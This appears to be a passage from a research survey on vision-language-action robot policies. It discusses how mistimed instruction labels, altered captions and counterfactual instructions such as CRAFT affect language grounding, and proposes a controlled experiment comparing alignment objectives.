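This has a simple explanation in information theory. The information that an instruction $l$ and an action $a$ share, once the scene $s$ is known, satisfies

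$$I(l;a\mid s)\le H(l\mid s),$$

where $H(l\mid s)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If the scene allows only one instruction, this uncertainty is zero, and the instruction can't help predict the action. With ten equally likely instructions it is about 3.3 bits, which leaves room for language to matter.

The full model's 97.4% on LIBERO Goal shows that it uses language to choose among tasks it has practised, but not that it can recombine instructions, since the instructions were familiar.

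Removing the instruction only at test time raises a similar concern. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that with a blank instruction, π0.5 still succeeded in 50% of LIBERO trials and π0 in 25%. Their method raised the figure for π0 to 70%, which they count as robustness. But the policies had no instruction to follow, so they must have succeeded by guessing the task from the scene.

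Such scenes can also hide the effect of mistimed labels. In the six-clip example, a closed drawer means "open it", an open drawer with the block on the desk means "pick it up", and a block in the gripper means "put it in the drawer". If every recording follows this sequence, a policy can do all three tasks while ignoring the labels. Labels that were on time, late or completely shuffled would give the same success rate, so a method that corrected the timing would appear useless. If researchers tested only that method and found a high score, it might instead appear to work perfectly.

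A test of label timing therefore needs states in which several instructions are possible and require different actions. For example, the robot should sometimes have to close the drawer after opening it, or put the block on a shelf after picking it up. Researchers should also report the score of a policy trained without language, so readers can tell how much of the result depends on the instructions.

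### Training on altered captions

One remedy is to train on the kind of altered captions that the tests use. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their generative model to accept correct captions and reject altered ones, which raised its score from 57.2 to 84.6. Using randomly chosen wrong captions instead gave only 59.7, so the small, plausible changes account for most of the gain. On altered captions written by people, the score rose less, from 66.8 to 78.3, perhaps because the model learned some patterns specific to the language model that wrote its training captions.

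Kim and colleagues added a loss that penalises the model when an altered description scores higher than the correct one, or when a heavily altered description scores higher than a lightly altered one. This raised accuracy on reordered events from 56.6% to 65.4%. Retrieval performance fell from 43.2% to 42.4%, so a comparison based on retrieval alone would have favoured the model that was less accurate on reordered events.

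Joining four short clips and their captions into one long example for pretraining raised order accuracy further, to 68.2%. Because the clips start out separate, their boundaries are known exactly. Sequences for a robot dataset could be made the same way, although the jumps between clips would make them useless for learning transitions.

*The Shape of Time* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2026) reordered the video instead of the caption. Its loss pushes a video's representation away from those of the same frames in a different order. On one test of matching captions to videos, this raised a model's score from 50.0% to 57.2%, but its score for matching videos to captions fell from 31.8% to 29.0%. Most other results improved, but none of these experiments trained a policy.

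### Counterfactual instructions for a policy

For a policy, the equivalent is to keep the camera image and change the instruction. The difficulty is that the new instruction may require an action that nobody recorded. Yang and colleagues borrow the action from another demonstration, in a method called CRAFT:

1. A vision-language model divides each demonstration into skills, such as picking up the yellow cube.
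2. The method takes an image from a demonstration and pairs it with an instruction for a combination that was never demonstrated.
3. If the change affects only a later skill, the recorded action is still correct. A robot reaching for the yellow cube should keep reaching, whichever plate comes next.
4. If the change affects the current skill, the method finds another demonstration of the skill that is now required. It combines the image information from that demonstration with the skill representation from the altered pair, and trains the policy to predict the action recorded there.

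An additional loss makes the skill representation reusable. It requires a representation taken from another demonstration of the same skill to predict the action better than one taken from a demonstration of a different skill.

CRAFT raised π0.5's success rate on new combinations of cube and plate from 8.4% with standard fine-tuning of the whole model to 84.2%, and GR00T's from 1.1% to 72.1%. With the button press, π0.5 reached 62.6% and GR00T reached 31.9%. Both kinds of altered instruction were necessary. π0.5 scored 14.7% without the changes to later skills and 0.4% without the changes to the current skill. On a real robot, success on new combinations rose from 9 to 43 of 60 trials.

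These are large gains, but the test is easier than it looks. The altered instructions can only use the twelve combinations in the test, so the policy had already trained on them, though never with a matching demonstration. Holding some of them out of the altered instructions too would show whether the policy can handle a completely new combination. The method also assumes a fixed order of operations.

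Liu and colleagues changed the data more simply, by adding details such as the object's position and the robot's grasp to the instructions. They used a new verb only where the recording contained that action. These changes raised π0.5's success rate from 42% to 54%, and the language part of their evidence score from 0.24 to 0.47. Paraphrases raised the success rate to 44% and the language score to 0.28. Adding relabelled segments of random and failed movements, and distracting objects in the camera view, raised the success rate to 84%.

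Lian and colleagues changed the objective so that the policy's internal action representation must help predict the instruction beyond what the scene alone allows. Average success on four tasks in SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The change is useful for making a policy depend on language, but these four tasks don't test held-out combinations.

### When the wrong caption is right

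Training against altered captions relies on the original caption fitting the video. If the original is late, the altered version can be the correct one. In the six-clip example, clip 6 shows the robot putting the block in the drawer but is labeled "pick up the red block". Replacing the action might give "put away the red block", and the loss would then push the clip away from its correct description.

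Bansal and colleagues remove altered captions that don't contradict the original. For example, "a person riding a car" can still be true of a person riding a Mustang. But this filter compares one text with another, and "put away" contradicts "pick up", so it would keep the harmful example.

Changes to order and coverage can fail in the same way. If a teacher describes two events in the wrong order, swapping the descriptions puts them in the correct order. VideoComp also creates mismatches by pairing a stretch of video with sentences from an overlapping stretch. With the late labels, the video for the first two sentences runs from clip 2 to clip 6. The supposedly wrong text, "pick up the red block" followed by "put it in the drawer", describes clips 4 to 6 exactly.

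CRAFT is vulnerable to mistimed boundaries between skills. Suppose a demonstration places a yellow cube on the yellow plate, and the boundary after "pick" is marked a few steps late. During those steps, the robot is already moving towards the yellow plate. When CRAFT changes only the destination to the green plate, it treats those steps as part of picking up the cube and keeps the recorded actions. The policy then learns to move towards the yellow plate when asked for the green one, which is the habit CRAFT is meant to remove.

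One safeguard is to reject any altered caption that resembles a label from a neighbouring window. Like leaving a gap around each label in contrastive training, this removes many false negatives but also some of the most useful comparisons. Reordering the frames avoids the problem of late labels because it doesn't use the labels. It still produces false negatives, though, since swapping two nearly identical idle frames changes almost nothing.

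### A controlled comparison

To find out which training objective best helps a policy combine instructions, researchers would need to vary the labels and the objective while keeping everything else the same. A simulator that records the true instruction at every step would make this possible.

The recordings should contain the subtasks in many orders, in scenes where several instructions are possible. Every verb and every object should appear in training, but some pairs should not. Those pairs must also be absent from any altered captions, extra labels and text used to train the video-language model on this task. The researchers would then damage copies of the labels in known ways:

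- Shift every label by the same amount, from a fraction of a typical behaviour to twice its length.
- Shift each label by a different random amount.
- Delete a quarter or half of the labels.
- Swap some neighbouring labels, as a forgetful teacher might.

Each objective would then assign labels to the same recordings. The comparison should include bags of candidate labels, contrastive training with wide or weighted windows, DTW with and without dropping, joint alignment and policy learning, and predicted or soft boundaries. Methods that learn boundaries need a few well-timed labels, so every other method should get them too.

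For a fair comparison, each method could assign a weight to every instruction at every step, as TACO does, and the same policy would then train on the weighted cloning loss. A dropped step would have zero weight for every instruction. This setup tests how well each objective assigns labels. Joint methods should also be tested with the policy they learned during alignment, since some of their benefit may come from learning the alignment and the policy together.

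Three more policies would put the results in context: one trained with the true labels, one with the damaged labels taken at face value, and one without language. If their success rates with true and damaged labels are $S_{\text{true}}$ and $S_{\text{damaged}}$, a method with success rate $S$ recovers

$$\frac{S-S_{\text{damaged}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{damaged}}}$$

of the loss. Researchers should calculate this separately for single familiar instructions, chains and held-out pairs. A method that recovered 80% of the loss on chains and 10% on held-out pairs would be good at repairing transitions but of little help with recombination.

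The policy trained with true labels must do reasonably well on the held-out pairs, or the other methods will have no lost performance to recover. Correct timing doesn't guarantee this. Yang and colleagues' demonstrations each have one correct instruction for the whole task, so their labels can't be late. Yet fine-tuning the whole model reached at most 8.4% on new combinations, and fine-tuning only part of it reached at most 46.3%. The comparison may therefore need counterfactual instructions or a similar remedy in every condition. Otherwise, all the methods could score near zero on recombination for reasons unrelated to timing.

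Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Hoepner and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on true, predicted and random windows, which isolates the effect of boundaries well, but they didn't hold out combinations of words. Yang and colleagues did, and they compared several objectives on the same demonstrations, but they didn't vary the timing of labels.

A smaller version could build on Yang and colleagues' benchmark. CRAFT already divides the demonstrations into skills, so researchers could shift those boundaries by known amounts and retrain the policy. Testing each policy from all 50 starting states in each of the twelve new combinations would give 600 trials per policy. At success rates near 50%, the difference between two policies would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so researchers could detect differences of 6 points or more. They would also need several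 training runs per condition, because the published averages come from repeated tests of a single trained policy.
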